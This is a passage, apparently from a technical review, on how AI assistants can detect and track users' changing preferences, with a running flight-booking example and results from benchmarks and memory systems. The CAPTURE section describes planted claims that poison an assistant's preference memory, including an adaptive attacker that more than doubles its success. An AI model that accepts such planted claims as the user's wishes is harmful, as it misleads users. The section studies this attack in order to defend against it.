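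Researchers can estimate random error separately from real change if they measure people more than twice. Random error lowers the correlation between two measurements even when they are taken close together, while real change lowers it further as the time between them grows. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity of risk preference measures* used this idea to estimate reliability, the share of the differences between people that is not random error, from many earlier studies. Reliability was about 0.61 for people's descriptions of their own willingness to take risks and 0.25 for behavioural measures, such as choices between gambles.

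About three quarters of the differences in those choices were therefore noise. This is a reason to ask Dana how she feels about tight connections as well as watch which ones she books, although she could give the same answer each time and still be wrong.

### Thirteen weeks of everyday preferences

Few studies track people's everyday preferences through events in their lives. Li, Paranjape and colleagues (2026) collected such data for *HorizonBench*, their test of AI models, so that the preferences of its simulated users would change at a realistic rate. They surveyed 160 people seven times over 13 weeks. In each survey, participants used a seven-point scale to rate 52 preferences on subjects such as food, daily routines, risk and planning. They also named something new they planned to do in the next two weeks, then chose and rated six preferences it might affect. In the following survey,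 they reported whether it had happened and rated the same six again. The dataset contains 83,024 ratings.

The main estimate uses 470 events that had happened or were under way and had complete ratings. After 17.5% of them (95% confidence interval 13.2% to 21.9%), two to five of the six preferences had moved by at least three points. The ratings that moved this far changed by 3.64 points on average, more than half the length of the scale.

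The result depends heavily on the definition of a large move:

| Minimum move | Events after which two to five of the six ratings moved that far |
|---|---|
| 1 point | 69.6% |
| 2 points | 45.7% |
| 3 points | 17.5% |
| 4 points | 6.6% |

The researchers chose this definition because a change in their simulation affects two to five related preferences. The definition excludes events after which only one rating or all six changed, so it doesn't measure the overall probability that an event changes a preference.

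Participants also predicted their own future ratings. Researchers could use these predictions to test for projection bias, the tendency to overestimate how closely our future tastes will resemble our present ones. If people have this bias, their predicted ratings should change less over time than their actual ratings do. Li and colleagues explain this test but report no results from it, so the published analysis doesn't show how well people foresaw their own changes. How well people foresee such changes matters for Dana's assistant because it might have asked her before the birth how she would want to travel afterwards.

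The sample was unusual. About 87% of the participants worked in data annotation or AI training, and nearly all were under 40. People had also planned the events, so the 17.5% figure is weak evidence about a sudden illness or the loss of a job.

### What a comparison would add

The 6–20% from the kidney study and the 17.5% from the 13-week study measure different things. The first is how often people departed from their usual answer to a moral choice over several days, while the second is how often a group of everyday preferences changed a lot over two weeks. Neither percentage is the probability that a particular changed answer reflects a real change.

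Noise alone could produce a figure like 17.5%. Suppose that no one's preferences change, but each rating has a 13% chance of moving three points or more because of mood or carelessness. If the six ratings move independently, between two and five of them will move that far about 18% of the time. A 13% rate is plausible, since 14% of the ratings in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study crossed the midpoint within a week, by an average of 3.6 points. Everyday tastes may be steadier than judgements about sacrificing strangers, but the published estimate doesn't show whether they are.

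Independent noise, the simplest version of this explanation, would move an average of 2.2 ratings in the events that met the definition. The actual average was 2.6, so the large moves came in clusters. The clusters could come from something that affected several related preferences, or from a participant rushing through one survey.

A comparison with people whose planned event didn't happen would help separate these explanations. Li and colleagues recorded which plans people had cancelled or delayed, but left them out of the estimate. If the same pattern of large moves followed 12% of the cancelled plans, only about five or six of the 17.5 points could be due to the events. The comparison would be imperfect, because whatever made someone cancel a hiking trip, such as an injury, could also change their preferences. Preferences may also start to change before the plan is made. Someone who is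 growing tired of the city may book a hiking trip for that reason, and the estimate would then wrongly attribute the change to the trip.

A test-retest baseline would measure the noise directly. Researchers would ask the same question twice, close enough together that a real change is unlikely, and compare those answers with answers two weeks apart. If the noise is independent of the change and equally large each time, then

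variance of the two-week difference = 2 × variance of the noise + variance of the real change

Suppose people rate the same things twice. If the difference between their two ratings has a variance of 2.0 after an hour and 2.5 after two weeks, then 2.0 of the two-week variance is noise and 0.5, or a fifth, is real change. But people may remember the rating they gave an hour earlier, which would make the noise look smaller than it is.

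The kidney study already contains a similar baseline, since every repeated pair appeared twice in the same session. However, its measure of response stability combines answers given minutes apart with answers given days apart. Measuring them separately would show how much of the 6–20% arises within a single session.

Neither baseline would show why a particular person changed. Keswani and colleagues conclude that researchers can't learn this from choices alone and also need people's reasons. The 13-week dataset includes written explanations for some ratings that differed from people's forecasts. Dana's assistant could ask her why she no longer accepts layovers. It would learn about her values if she said "I want to be home for bedtime", but only about a problem with one connection if she said "I keep missing that connection". Her explanation may still be incomplete. Among participants who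 finished all five kidney sessions, even those whose answers were most stable said they relied on more features than their choices reflected.

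## How should the stored estimate be revised when the person says something new?

Even if Dana explains why she no longer accepts layovers, the assistant has to decide how much her new answer should count against everything she said and did before. Ordinary Bayesian updating gives each piece of evidence the same influence however old it is, which is why ten one-stop bookings in the earlier example kept the assistant from recognising a change for a year.

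The longer the assistant has known Dana, the longer it can take to notice that she has changed. Suppose she has chosen the cheap flight 40 times, and the assistant predicts that she will choose whichever kind of flight she has chosen more often. If she switches to nonstops, she has to choose 41 of them before the prediction changes. At one trip a month, that takes almost three and a half years. The Bayesian comparison between the student's and the parent's weights has the same problem. After 40 bookings of the $250 one-stop flight, it takes 45 bookings of the nonstop to bring the odds back to even.

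### Discounting old evidence

The most direct remedy is to give older evidence less weight. Each time Dana makes a new choice, the assistant multiplies the weight of every earlier choice by a discount factor γ, such as 0.9. Her 40 cheap flights have a combined weight of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, or 9.85. After she chooses six nonstops, the cheap flights still outweigh them by 5.24 to 4.69. After a seventh, the nonstops outweigh the cheap flights by 5.22 to 4.71, so the assistant needs seven contrary choices instead of 41.

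Zhang, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Large Language Models as Discounted Bayesian Filters*, give the version for a full set of probabilities:

p′(θ) ∝ p(θ | evidence so far)^γ

Before using a new piece of evidence, the system raises its old probabilities to the power γ, which brings them closer together. It then applies Bayes' rule. Old evidence keeps its full weight at γ = 1 and almost none when γ is near 0. At γ = 0.9, the comparison between the student's and the parent's weights needs eight nonstop flights instead of 45.

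Forgetting older choices makes the estimate more sensitive to chance. At γ = 0.9, the weights never add up to more than 10, and even after hundreds of flights the estimate is about as noisy as a plain average of 19 choices. Suppose Dana keeps the student's values and picks the cheap flight 68% of the time. After 100 choices, a plain count would wrongly favour nonstops less than once in 1,000 times. The discounted count would do so about 5% of the time, and more choices would not lower that rate.

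*LATTE* (2026), which presents a method for forecasting how a user's tastes will change, proves that a long-run average can be more accurate than the latest reading when real drift is small compared with the noise. Much of the week-to-week change in people's answers seems to be noise, so an assistant that forgets old answers quickly would often be updating its estimate in response to random variation.

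Language models seem to discount old evidence even when they aren't told to. Zhang and colleagues gave three small models sequences of 100 observations, such as rolls of a loaded die, in which the pattern changed after the fiftieth. The discount factor that best described each model's predictions was always below 1, and it was lower for versions trained to follow instructions. An assistant that pastes Dana's history into a prompt may therefore be discounting her older remarks at a rate that nobody chose. The experiment doesn't show what that rate would be, though, because die rolls are very different from remarks about layovers.

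### Letting the weights drift

Discounting of this kind depends on how many choices Dana has made, not on how much time has passed. A state-space model brings in time by assuming that her values move a little between observations:

θₜ = θₜ₋₁ + wₜ

yₜ = θₜ + vₜ

Here θₜ is her true value in month t, such as the amount she would pay to avoid a stop, and wₜ is a small random change with variance Q. What she says, yₜ, equals her true value plus an error vₜ with variance R. If both kinds of randomness follow bell curves, a procedure called the Kalman filter gives the exact Bayesian answer, as *Filtering Beats Fine Tuning* (2026) explains. For a single value it is short:

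K = (P + Q) / (P + Q + R)

new estimate = old estimate + K × (what she said − old estimate)

P is the variance of the old estimate, and K is the share of the gap that the update closes.

Suppose the assistant thinks Dana would pay $50 to avoid a stop, give or take $20, so the variance P is 400. It expects her value to drift by about $10 a month (Q = 100) and her stated amounts to be off by about $40 (R = 1,600). Then she says she would pay $300. K is 500/2,100, or 0.24, and the estimate rises to about $110. If she hadn't mentioned the subject for nine months, drift would have added 900 to the variance instead of 100. K would be 0.45, and the same remark would raise the estimate to about $162. If Q were zero, K would shrink with every observation, and the estimate would again fall behind as her value changed.

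Researchers have used such models in recommender systems for years. *Dynamic Matrix Factorization* (2011) treats each user's tastes as changing and the items as fixed, and *A Collaborative Kalman Filter for Time-Evolving Dyadic Processes* (2015) also estimates how fast the tastes change. When the evidence is choices rather than amounts, a dynamic version of the Bradley-Terry model lets the scores change over time. *A Spectral Approach for the Dynamic Bradley-Terry Model* (2023) traces this model to the analysis of sports results, where a player's strength changes between matches much as Dana's dislike of layovers changes between trips.

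Drift models are slow to follow sudden changes. If Dana's value jumps to $300 when her child is born and she repeats that figure every month, the filter takes seven months to come within $50 of it. A larger Q would speed this up, but it would also make the estimate jumpier in years without a sudden change.

### Detecting a sudden change

Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, assume instead that values stay constant for a while and then change abruptly. Their method tracks the "run length", which is the number of observations since the last change. At each step, the run either grows by one or starts again from zero:

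P(run grows to r + 1) ∝ P(run was r) × P(observation | run r) × (1 − H)

P(run restarts) ∝ Σ P(run was r) × P(observation | run r) × H

H is the hazard, the probability of a change at any given step. The system keeps a probability for every possible run length and averages the predictions for each one, weighted by those probabilities, so it never has to declare that a change has happened.

Suppose H, the chance that Dana's values change before a given booking, is 1 in 50, and she has booked 40 cheap flights in a row. If her values haven't changed, a standard estimate gives her a 1 in 42 chance of booking a nonstop next. If they have changed and the assistant knows nothing about the new ones, the chance is 1 in 2. Booking one nonstop raises the probability of a change from 2% to about 30%. If her next booking is also a nonstop, the probability rises to about 86%, but if she goes back to the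 cheap flight, it falls to 13%.

Two nonstops are now enough, compared with 7 for the discounted count and 41 for the plain one. But she could also have chosen two nonstops because of a bad back or a work event she had to reach on time, and the method would treat those choices the same way. It also assumes that the values after a change are unrelated to the values before, so detecting a change would erase everything the assistant had learned, including her dislike of landing after midnight. Running a separate detector for each preference avoids this but leaves each detector with less evidence. Adams and MacKay tested their method on well-drilling measurements, stock returns and coal-mining disasters, all of which supply far more data than one traveller does.

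Once a change looks likely, the assistant should also become more willing to try things. *Thompson Sampling in Switching Environments with Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2013) uses the run length to choose among options whose payoffs can switch. The simplest version is to reset the rate of exploration when the person's preferences change and continue learning, as *Learning What Information to Give in Partially Observed Domains* (Chitnis, Kaelbling and Lozano-Pérez, 2018) suggests for a robot that reports to a human.

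### Training on dated preferences

Developers face the same problem when they train a language model on preferences collected over several years. In direct preference optimization (DPO), a common training method, each example pairs an answer that someone preferred with one that they rejected, and training shifts the model towards the preferred answer. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, added a discount for age:

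loss = −Σ γ^(T − tᵢ − 1) × log σ(hᵢ)

Here tᵢ is the time of comparison i and T is the present. The term hᵢ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. With γ = 0.95, a comparison 50 steps older than the newest counts for about 8% as much.

Son and colleagues divide the resulting error into learning error, which comes from having too few examples, and tracking error, which comes from old examples that no longer apply. A heavier discount increases learning error and reduces tracking error. For a simplified class of models, they balance the two with γ = 1 − √(B/(dT)), where d is the number of weights to learn and B is an upper limit on how much preferences change in total. If B is four times as large, the discount per step should be twice as heavy. Nobody knows B in advance, so in practice someone has to guess how changeable people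 are, as with every method so far.

The researchers tested the method by simulating drift in existing datasets, for example by switching partway through from one automatic judge of answers to another. When most of the labels flipped shortly before the present, ordinary DPO mainly learned the outdated ones, and the discounted version was up to 20 percentage points more accurate. The two did equally well when nothing changed. In one set of experiments, the researchers calculated γ from the date of the change, which a developer would rarely know. The method also produces one model for everyone, so it suits a shift in public opinion better than a change in one traveller's preferences.

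A later method, from *Overcoming State Inertia* (Liao, 2025), adjusts the rate of forgetting to what the user has just said. Earlier turns of the conversation lose weight faster when the latest remark closely resembles one of them, because a reversal such as "I don't love X" looks a lot like "I love X". But resemblance is only a rough guide to conflict. If Dana said "I love JetBlue" twice, earlier turns would lose weight quickly even though nothing had changed. The method could also miss a real conflict between remarks with hardly a word in common, as in Liao's motivating example of a fan of spicy food who now has a stomach ache.

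### Editing a text memory

An assistant with a text profile has to decide what to do with a whole sentence, such as "Takes one stop to save money", because it can't move the sentence part of the way towards a new value as it could a number.

The easiest policy is to add every new remark and keep the old ones, but this can do worse than storing nothing. In the simulated tasks in *TEPA* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026), the right choice reversed partway through. During the reversal, a system that kept all its memories active succeeded 21.0% of the time, compared with 30.9% for a system without any memory. A system that overwrote an entry whenever it had a new success also scored 21.0%, because it kept following the old entry and so rarely had a new success to record.

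TEPA counts the observations that support an entry, s, and those that conflict with it, f. It retires the entry when (s + 1)/(s + f + 2) falls below 0.3, or when the entry has failed in most of its recent cases. With this policy the system succeeded 95.0% of the time. After Dana's 40 cheap flights, the ratio alone would take 95 contrary choices to retire the entry, while the check on recent cases can retire it after three outcomes. TEPA moves retired entries to an archive, so they are available if she changes back.

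When new facts arrived as plain statements, overwriting did as well as TEPA. Retiring entries had an advantage when a system had to infer the change from its own failures. In all these tests, fixed rules identified which entries were about the same subject, a task that is much harder in free conversation.

A new remark may also conflict with an old entry without replacing it. *MemConflict* (2026) points out that one memory store can contain outdated preferences, contradictory statements and preferences that hold only under some condition, all at once. An assistant therefore needs more options than keeping or overwriting. Suppose Dana's profile says "Takes one stop to save money":

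| Action | What the assistant comes across | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | "Sure, I just love paying full fare" | Leaves the entry alone |
| Add | "I need help with the stroller" | Writes a new entry beside it |
| Restrict | "Nonstop when the baby's with me" | Limits the old entry to trips alone |
| Replace | "I'm done with layovers for good" | Retires the old entry and writes a new one |
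| Hold | A forwarded email says she now flies nonstop | Stores the claim but doesn't use it until something confirms it |
| Ask | "I can't face another layover" | Asks whether she means this trip or all trips |

Each action can fail differently, so *MemOps* (2026), a test of memory systems, checks the steps separately. For example, it checks whether a system chose the right entry to change and whether the system wrote the right value.

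Some products resolve common conflicts with fixed rules of precedence. The *Qwen-Audio-Agent Technical Report* (2026) describes a voice assistant that ranks the current request above stored preferences, and stated preferences above inferred ones. The assistant adds an inferred preference only after consistent evidence from several sessions, and it can't automatically restore one that the user has rejected. These rules keep preferences inferred from Dana's old habits from overriding her corrections, but they don't cover what to do when she says two different things a year apart.

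People don't always want a system to replace a stored preference without asking, even when there is good evidence that the preference has changed. Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, had annotators choose between possible replies in 500 dialogues. When the user's preference was settled, annotators chose the reply that simply acted on it 90% of the time. When newer evidence had overturned the preference, their choices were spread almost evenly: 26% for acting on the new preference, 25% for checking first, 23% for offering options and 20% for asking an open question. The annotators were reading other people's conversations, and they might have less patience with questions in their own.

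### CAPTURE

In *CAPTURE*, Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026) built a system that chooses among these six actions. They designed it for assistants that read documents and web pages as well as the user's messages, so a statement about the user's preferences may come from someone else.

A small language model first reads each message or document and records any preference it finds, along with whether the preference applies everywhere or only in one setting, whether it sounds lasting or temporary, and where it came from. About seven in ten messages and documents contain no preference. A second component, the "gate", combines this record with a running summary of the user's history and assigns a probability to each of the six actions.

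The memory has three layers that fade at different speeds. An entry's confidence after t days without new support is

confidence = c₀ × m × e^(−λt)

where c₀ is the confidence at the time of writing, m is a multiplier between 0 and 1 that the system learns, and λ is the layer's decay rate.

| Layer | Example | λ per day | Half-life | Share left after 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Wants to be home for bedtime | 0.01 | 69 days | 74% |
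| Contextual | Nonstop when the baby comes along | 0.1 | 7 days | 5% |
| Transient | Avoid Chicago during this week's storm | 0.5 | 1.4 days | Almost none |

One remark can't replace a stable entry. The user has to give strong evidence in two separate sessions, or three times in one session. A pending claim falls to 15% of its starting value in 14 days, and the system then drops it unless something has confirmed it.

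These rates would work badly for Dana, who flies once a month. Hossain and colleagues chose them using simulated conversations in which events were typically eight hours apart and never more than two weeks apart. Dana's rule about the baby would lose 95% of its strength before her next trip, and the system would drop a claim that was on hold before she had a chance to confirm it. A sensible rate depends on how often a subject comes up as well as how lasting the preference is.

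CAPTURE asks the user a question when the gate's probabilities are too evenly spread, as measured by entropy (see the discussion of questions). The threshold is about 1.8 bits, and the maximum is 2.6, when all six actions are equally likely. Suppose Dana says "no more layovers" and the gate assigns 40% to replacing the entry, 30% to restricting it, 20% to holding the claim and 10% to keeping the entry as it is. The entropy is 1.85 bits, so CAPTURE asks. If the gate assigned 85% to replacing and 3% to each of the other five actions, the entropy would be 0.96 bits and CAPTURE would act without asking. The researchers set the threshold to allow at most one question in twelve interactions. The rule is based only on the gate's uncertainty, whereas a full rule for asking would also take into account how serious a mistake would be.

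### Why recency and source are not enough

Two clues are easy to check when a statement contradicts the memory: how long ago something last confirmed the old entry, and which channel the new statement came through. Hossain and colleagues prove a limit on every rule that uses only these two:

share of planted claims accepted + share of genuine changes rejected ≥ 1 − δ

Here δ measures how well the two clues distinguish genuine changes from claims planted by someone else, when the planter imitates genuine changes as closely as possible. It is 1 when the clues separate the two perfectly and 0 when the two look the same. At 0, a rule that accepts 80% of genuine changes must also accept 80% of planted claims. Making the rule stricter or more lenient reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

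The clues fail because planted claims and genuine changes of mind can both arrive either in the user's own messages or in outside documents. Dana might paste a paragraph from a travel site into the chat, and the system would label the words as hers. Or her real change of mind might reach the assistant in a meeting summary, which looks like an outside document. For the attacks in their tests, the researchers estimated the difference at 0.34, so the two error rates had to total at least 66%. A rule that trusted only the user's own channel accepted 21% of the planted claims and rejected 46% of the genuine changes, for a total of 67%, close to the minimum.

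To do better, a system needs more information. It can look at the user's whole history, for example whether she has wavered on the same point before, or it can ask her. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the history will be enough, since a patient attacker may be able to imitate the history too.

### How well CAPTURE worked

Hossain and colleagues tested CAPTURE on 480 simulated conversations with 96 simulated users. In one group of conversations, users really changed their minds. In another, they were sarcastic, made typing errors or gave only weak hints. A third group contained planted claims.

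| Method | Genuine changes followed | False updates from ambiguous remarks | Planted claims that affected a reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour recent memories | 85.7% | 41.2% | 51.6% |
| Replace any contradicted entry | 81.5% | 24.1% | 34.8% |
| Trust only the user's channel | 74.1% | 19.6% | 20.0% |
| Same training, simpler memory | 82.1% | 12.4% | 15.9% |
| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 8.9% | 11.5% |

CAPTURE correctly followed 83.5% of genuine changes and made false updates after only 8.9% of ambiguous remarks. Favouring recent memories caught slightly more genuine changes but led to false updates after about 40% of ambiguous remarks. Most of the changes CAPTURE missed were ones users had hinted at but not stated. When a user wanted different things in different settings, CAPTURE restricted the old entry in 71% of cases, compared with 4% for the method that replaces contradicted entries.

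The fourth row is the most informative comparison. This baseline learned from the same labelled examples as CAPTURE and could ask questions, but it had no layers and no continuous model of time. A language model compared each system's replies with those of an unpersonalised assistant, and preferred CAPTURE's 71.5% of the time and the baseline's 69.3%. The 2.2-point difference is statistically significant (95% interval 0.6 to 3.9) but small. Most of the improvement therefore came from training on examples of real and apparent changes. Removing CAPTURE's layers lowered the share of genuine changes it followed by 5.4 points, but the baseline, which never had layers, was only 1.4 points behind.

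An attacker who adapts to the system does much better. When the researchers gave a simulated attacker CAPTURE's published weights and let it search for effective wording, planted claims affected 24.7% of replies, more than twice the earlier rate. Under the simple rule of trusting only the user's channel, they affected 22.1%, a difference that could be due to chance. CAPTURE's remaining advantage was that it followed more of the genuine changes.

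The test conversations were synthetic, and CAPTURE had been trained on other conversations from the same generator. The researchers also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, then added planted claims. On these histories, CAPTURE's lead over the method that replaces contradicted entries was 4.5 points, down from 5.4 on the synthetic conversations, and it led the baseline with the same training by 1.7 points. Few people change their values much in three weeks, so this test is better evidence about how well CAPTURE sorts everyday remarks than about how well it follows a change like Dana's.

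### Spreading a change to related preferences

Dana tells her assistant that she starts a new job on Monday. According to her profile, she leaves for Denver at 2 p.m. on Thursdays, keeps fares under $300 and avoids Chicago. She hasn't mentioned any of these preferences, but the new job may rule out the Thursday departure and could change her budget, though it doesn't affect her preference for avoiding Chicago.

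Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *STALE*, distinguish two ways a new remark can make an old one out of date. In the simpler case, both remarks concern the same thing, as when a user says she lives in Seattle and later mentions setting up utilities in Portland. In the other, the new remark is about something else. If a user who cycles to work says she has broken her leg, the assistant has to work out what the injury means for her commute. They tested both kinds by asking models directly whether the old belief still held, asking questions that wrongly assumed it did, and requesting plans that depended on it. The best model available to them in May 2026 answered 55.2% correctly. Models often found the new information but failed to use it.

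Some of the benchmark's labels treat uncertain inferences as certain. In one example, a user who was settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat, and the benchmark treats the Portland entry as out of date. But she might be on holiday in Arizona, so it would be sensible for an assistant to become less sure that she lives in Portland without deleting the entry.

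Common memory systems don't make this kind of inference. *Is Agent Memory a Database?* (2026) compares two of them. Mem0 overwrites or deletes the entry that a new fact contradicts, and Zep marks it as no longer valid while keeping the history. Neither re-examines other entries that depended on the contradicted one.

If the user model consists of numbers, Bayes' rule can spread a change automatically, provided that the system stores how the weights are related. For two weights a and b with bell-shaped uncertainty,

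expected change in b = ρ × (σ_b / σ_a) × change in a

where ρ is the correlation between them and σ is the uncertainty in each. Suppose the assistant is unsure by $40 about what Dana would pay to avoid a stop and by $10 about what she would pay to save an hour, with a correlation of 0.6. Evidence that raises the first estimate by $80 then raises the second by $12. The correlation usually has to come from other travellers, so the $12 is a guess about people like Dana, and a direct answer from her should easily override it.

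With a text profile, the assistant can check for outdated assumptions when it is about to use them. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) describes a system that drafts an answer, lists the premises behind the draft, and labels each one valid, stale or unknown. If the draft recommends a $280 flight at 2 p.m. on Thursday, it assumes that Dana is free that afternoon and that the $300 limit still applies. Both premises are now stale or at least unknown. With this check, the assistant doesn't have to review the whole profile after every piece of news, but it can still miss a conflict if its memory search doesn't find the remark about the job.

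The assistant should distinguish what the news implies from what it only makes more likely. If Dana's new hours are nine to five, the 2 p.m. flight no longer works, so the assistant can stop suggesting it. The woman with the broken leg can't cycle for now, but she may still love cycling, so her assistant should suspend that entry rather than delete it. A higher salary makes Dana more likely to pay more for a flight, but she may be saving for a house. The assistant should keep the $300 limit, mark it as uncertain, and bring it up the next time a much better flight costs $320.

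## How well do today's AI assistants keep up with changed preferences?

The assistant has to infer that a new job might affect Dana's $300 limit before it can treat the limit as uncertain. Li and colleagues built HorizonBench, published in November 2026, to test whether language models make this kind of inference.

### HorizonBench

Real chat logs rarely show when a person's preferences changed or why, so the researchers simulated users. Their program sets a user's preferences at each point in a six-month period, and a language model then writes conversations to match. Each life event has a 15% chance of changing the user's preferences, a rate based on the 13-week survey described earlier. When an event changes them, a short conversation refers to the event but not the new preferences. Later conversations sometimes reveal the new preferences.

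One simulated user, Mei Ling Chen, runs a restaurant in Philadelphia. After a breakup in September, she tells the assistant that she likes its stories and imagery. Her restaurant then has a fire, and in November she wins a national heritage award. In December, nervous about a radio debate the next day, she asks for "a confidence jolt". The model must choose which of five replies suits her best. One is a story about an advocate walking to City Hall, which fits what she wanted in September. The correct reply is a three-step plan, because the program's record shows that she has preferred plans since November. The other three offer questions to reflect on, quick tips or sympathy.

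The benchmark has 4,245 questions about 360 users, and 59% of them concern a preference that has changed. The average history is about as long as a 400-page book. Li and colleagues tested 25 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, ranging from GPT-4o to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models have since superseded all of them. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, answering 52.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 20% for guessing.

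All 25 models scored lower on changed preferences than on unchanged ones. Every model's errors also matched the old preference more often than the 25% expected if errors fell evenly on the four wrong replies. The average was 29.2%, and the excess was statistically significant for 23 models.

But both differences are small. The average score was 25.1% for changed preferences and 27.9% for unchanged ones, so these models would have done badly even if no user's preferences had changed.

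### Why the scores are so low

Part of the reason is how the researchers selected the questions. To remove questions that a model could answer without knowing the user, they gave each candidate question to five models that couldn't see the full history. They kept only the questions that all five got wrong, which eliminated more than 90% of the 45,006 candidates.

A model that can't work out what a user prefers is likely to pick the reply that would suit most people. The filter removes the questions where this works, so such a model can do worse than chance. Ten of the 25 models scored below 20%, including GPT-5 at 13.5%. When the researchers also kept questions that only three or four of the five models had got wrong, the average score was 38.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5 reached 73.7%. The 52.8% is therefore a score on questions chosen to be difficult, and it doesn't measure how often an assistant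 would misjudge Dana.

The evidence that models favour outdated preferences also depends on which of three language models generated the questions. On questions from OpenAI's o3, 38.2% of wrong answers matched the old preference, compared with 25.7% on Claude Sonnet 4.5's questions and 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash's. The latter two figures are about what evenly spread errors would produce. Almost all of the excess in the main results therefore comes from o3's questions, which make up less than a quarter of the benchmark. The drop in accuracy on changed preferences was more consistent, at 2.5 to 2.9 points for all three sets of questions.

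### Can anyone infer the new preference?

The test is fair only if the life event points to the preference that the program recorded. To check this, Li and colleagues showed three people the user's profile, the old preference and what the user had said about the event for each of 60 questions. At least two of them picked the recorded preference from five possibilities for 86.7% of the questions, and all three did for 70%. For the 36 questions where the event was the only evidence, at least two picked it 83.3% of the time.

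These people had an easier task than the models. They read one conversation and knew which preference to think about, which strongly hinted that the event had changed it. An assistant also has to decide whether the event changed anything. Under the program's rules, 85% of life events change nothing, so an assistant that heard about one event and kept the old preferences would often be right. That caution loses points on HorizonBench, because more than half of its questions are about preferences that did change.

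Some of the recorded changes may also be differences in context. Mei Ling might want stories after a breakup and a plan before a debate, in which case her September preference still holds.

The 25 models averaged only 29.9% even on the 42 questions where all three people agreed with the record, so unclear questions don't explain the low scores.

### Finding the evidence and drawing the conclusion

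A model might fail because it misses one conversation among 150 others, or because it doesn't infer what that conversation implies. To separate these explanations, the researchers cut the histories for 200 questions down to the relevant conversations and tested GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon on them. These were two of the newest models at the time, though OpenAI has since replaced GPT-6 Astra with GPT-6.2 Astra.

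| What the model read | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Full history | 28.5% | 63.5% |
| Relevant conversations only | 27.0% | 58.0% |
| Relevant conversations, plus a sentence stating the change | 49.0% | 69.0% |
| Its own notes on the relevant conversations | 21.5% | 42.0% |

Removing the irrelevant conversations did not help either model. Adding one sentence in which the user stated the new preference raised accuracy by 22 points for GPT-6 Astra and 11 for Gemini 4 Argon. Both models therefore had trouble inferring the new preference from the event, even when the evidence was in their input. Part of Gemini's gain may not have come from the sentence's content, because an irrelevant sentence about clearing out an email inbox raised its score by 4.6 points.

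GPT-6 Astra got half of the questions wrong even when the user had stated the change. Its score with the full history was also well below Claude Opus 4.5's score on the whole benchmark, so a newer model isn't necessarily better at keeping up with changed preferences.

For the last row of the table, each model wrote up to 400 words of notes and then answered from the notes alone. The instructions were to record any preference that had changed and why. Both models did worse than when they answered from the conversations, so their notes left out evidence they needed.

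Replacing the full history with a keyword search didn't help either. Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on changed preferences fell from 52.1% to 42.2%. The search, which was based on the question, found the conversation about the life event for 18.5% of questions, while picking at random would have found it for 22.1%. Mei Ling's question, for example, is about a radio debate, and nothing in its wording points to a conversation about a fire.

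Search can fail even when the user has complained openly. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Bother Me Again?*, tested preferences about how an assistant behaves, such as how often it sends reminders or asks for confirmation. They based four simulated users on television characters and followed each one through 99 sessions over four simulated months. Five of each user's preferences changed during that time. The researchers tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since superseded, and three other models. A model got credit only if it chose the right behaviour both before and after a change:

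| Memory | Right both before and after the change |
|---|---|
| None | 11.2% |
| Three systems that search stored memories | 10.8% to 15.0% |
| One notes file, which the model reads in full | 25.4% |
| None needed, because the model is told the current preference | 98.3% |

Without memory, a model falls back on its usual behaviour, which can't be right both before and after a preference changes. The search systems did little better, although they had stored the right information in the cases the researchers examined. In one case, a system retrieved an earlier unrequested reminder but not the user's objection to it, and the assistant wrongly chose to keep contacting the user unprompted.

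A memory system designed to record changes may do better. *Reglos* (2026) describes one that never overwrites an entry and records how each preference has changed. On PersonaMem-v2, a test of personalised answers based on long histories, it scored 67.7%, 13.9 points above the best of three established memory systems. That test doesn't include preferences that change because of life events, so it is unclear whether Reglos would help with questions like those in HorizonBench.

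These studies all used simulated users, whereas *AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) started from 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots. In one task, a model had to update a list of facts about a user after reading a new dialogue. A perfect match with a human-checked answer scored 1. GPT-5.2, now superseded, scored 0.78, the highest of seven models. Two human annotators' lists matched each other only to 0.84, so the best model was already close to the level of agreement between people, although Xiao and colleagues describe its score as a ceiling. GPT-5.2 had also written the new dialogues, which may have given it an advantage.

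### Preferences that form or give way during a task

Some preferences change within a single conversation. Dana may not know she wants a bassinet seat until the assistant mentions that one flight has them. She may also insist on a nonstop flight under $200, then have to settle for something else when there isn't one.

*ACCORD* (August 2026) tests such cases with simulated users in 100 shopping and 100 travel scenarios. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best of the five models, ahead of GPT-5.1, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 3.1 70B. Newer models have superseded all five. The table gives Claude's average score for each kind of preference with the standard prompt.

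| Kind of preference | Shopping | Travel |
|---|---|---|
| Firm, but not mentioned at first | 80% | 88% |
| Flexible, and not mentioned at first | 93% | 93% |
| Impossible to meet, so the user has to accept an alternative | 82% | 61% |
| Forms only when the assistant mentions a particular feature | 23% | 65% |

Flexible preferences earned partial credit even when the assistant missed them, which raises the scores in the second row.

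Claude met every preference in at most 29.1% of the shopping scenarios and 21.0% of the travel scenarios. This standard is strict because shopping scenarios averaged about five preferences and travel scenarios about eleven. A system that met each preference 80% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all five in 33% of cases and all eleven in 9%.

The lowest score in the table, 23%, partly reflects how the simulated shoppers behaved. They revealed this kind of preference only if the assistant named the exact feature, and deflected general questions. A real shopper might answer a general question such as "Is there anything else you'd like?" or spot the feature in a photograph. The paper calls these preferences the hardest in both domains, but in travel, three of the five models scored lower on preferences that were impossible to meet.

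The researchers also told the models to consider, before each step, whether they were unsure of the user's preferences. This made little difference to the stronger models, but weaker ones asked so many questions that they often ran out of turns before finishing the task.

### Knowing a preference without acting on it

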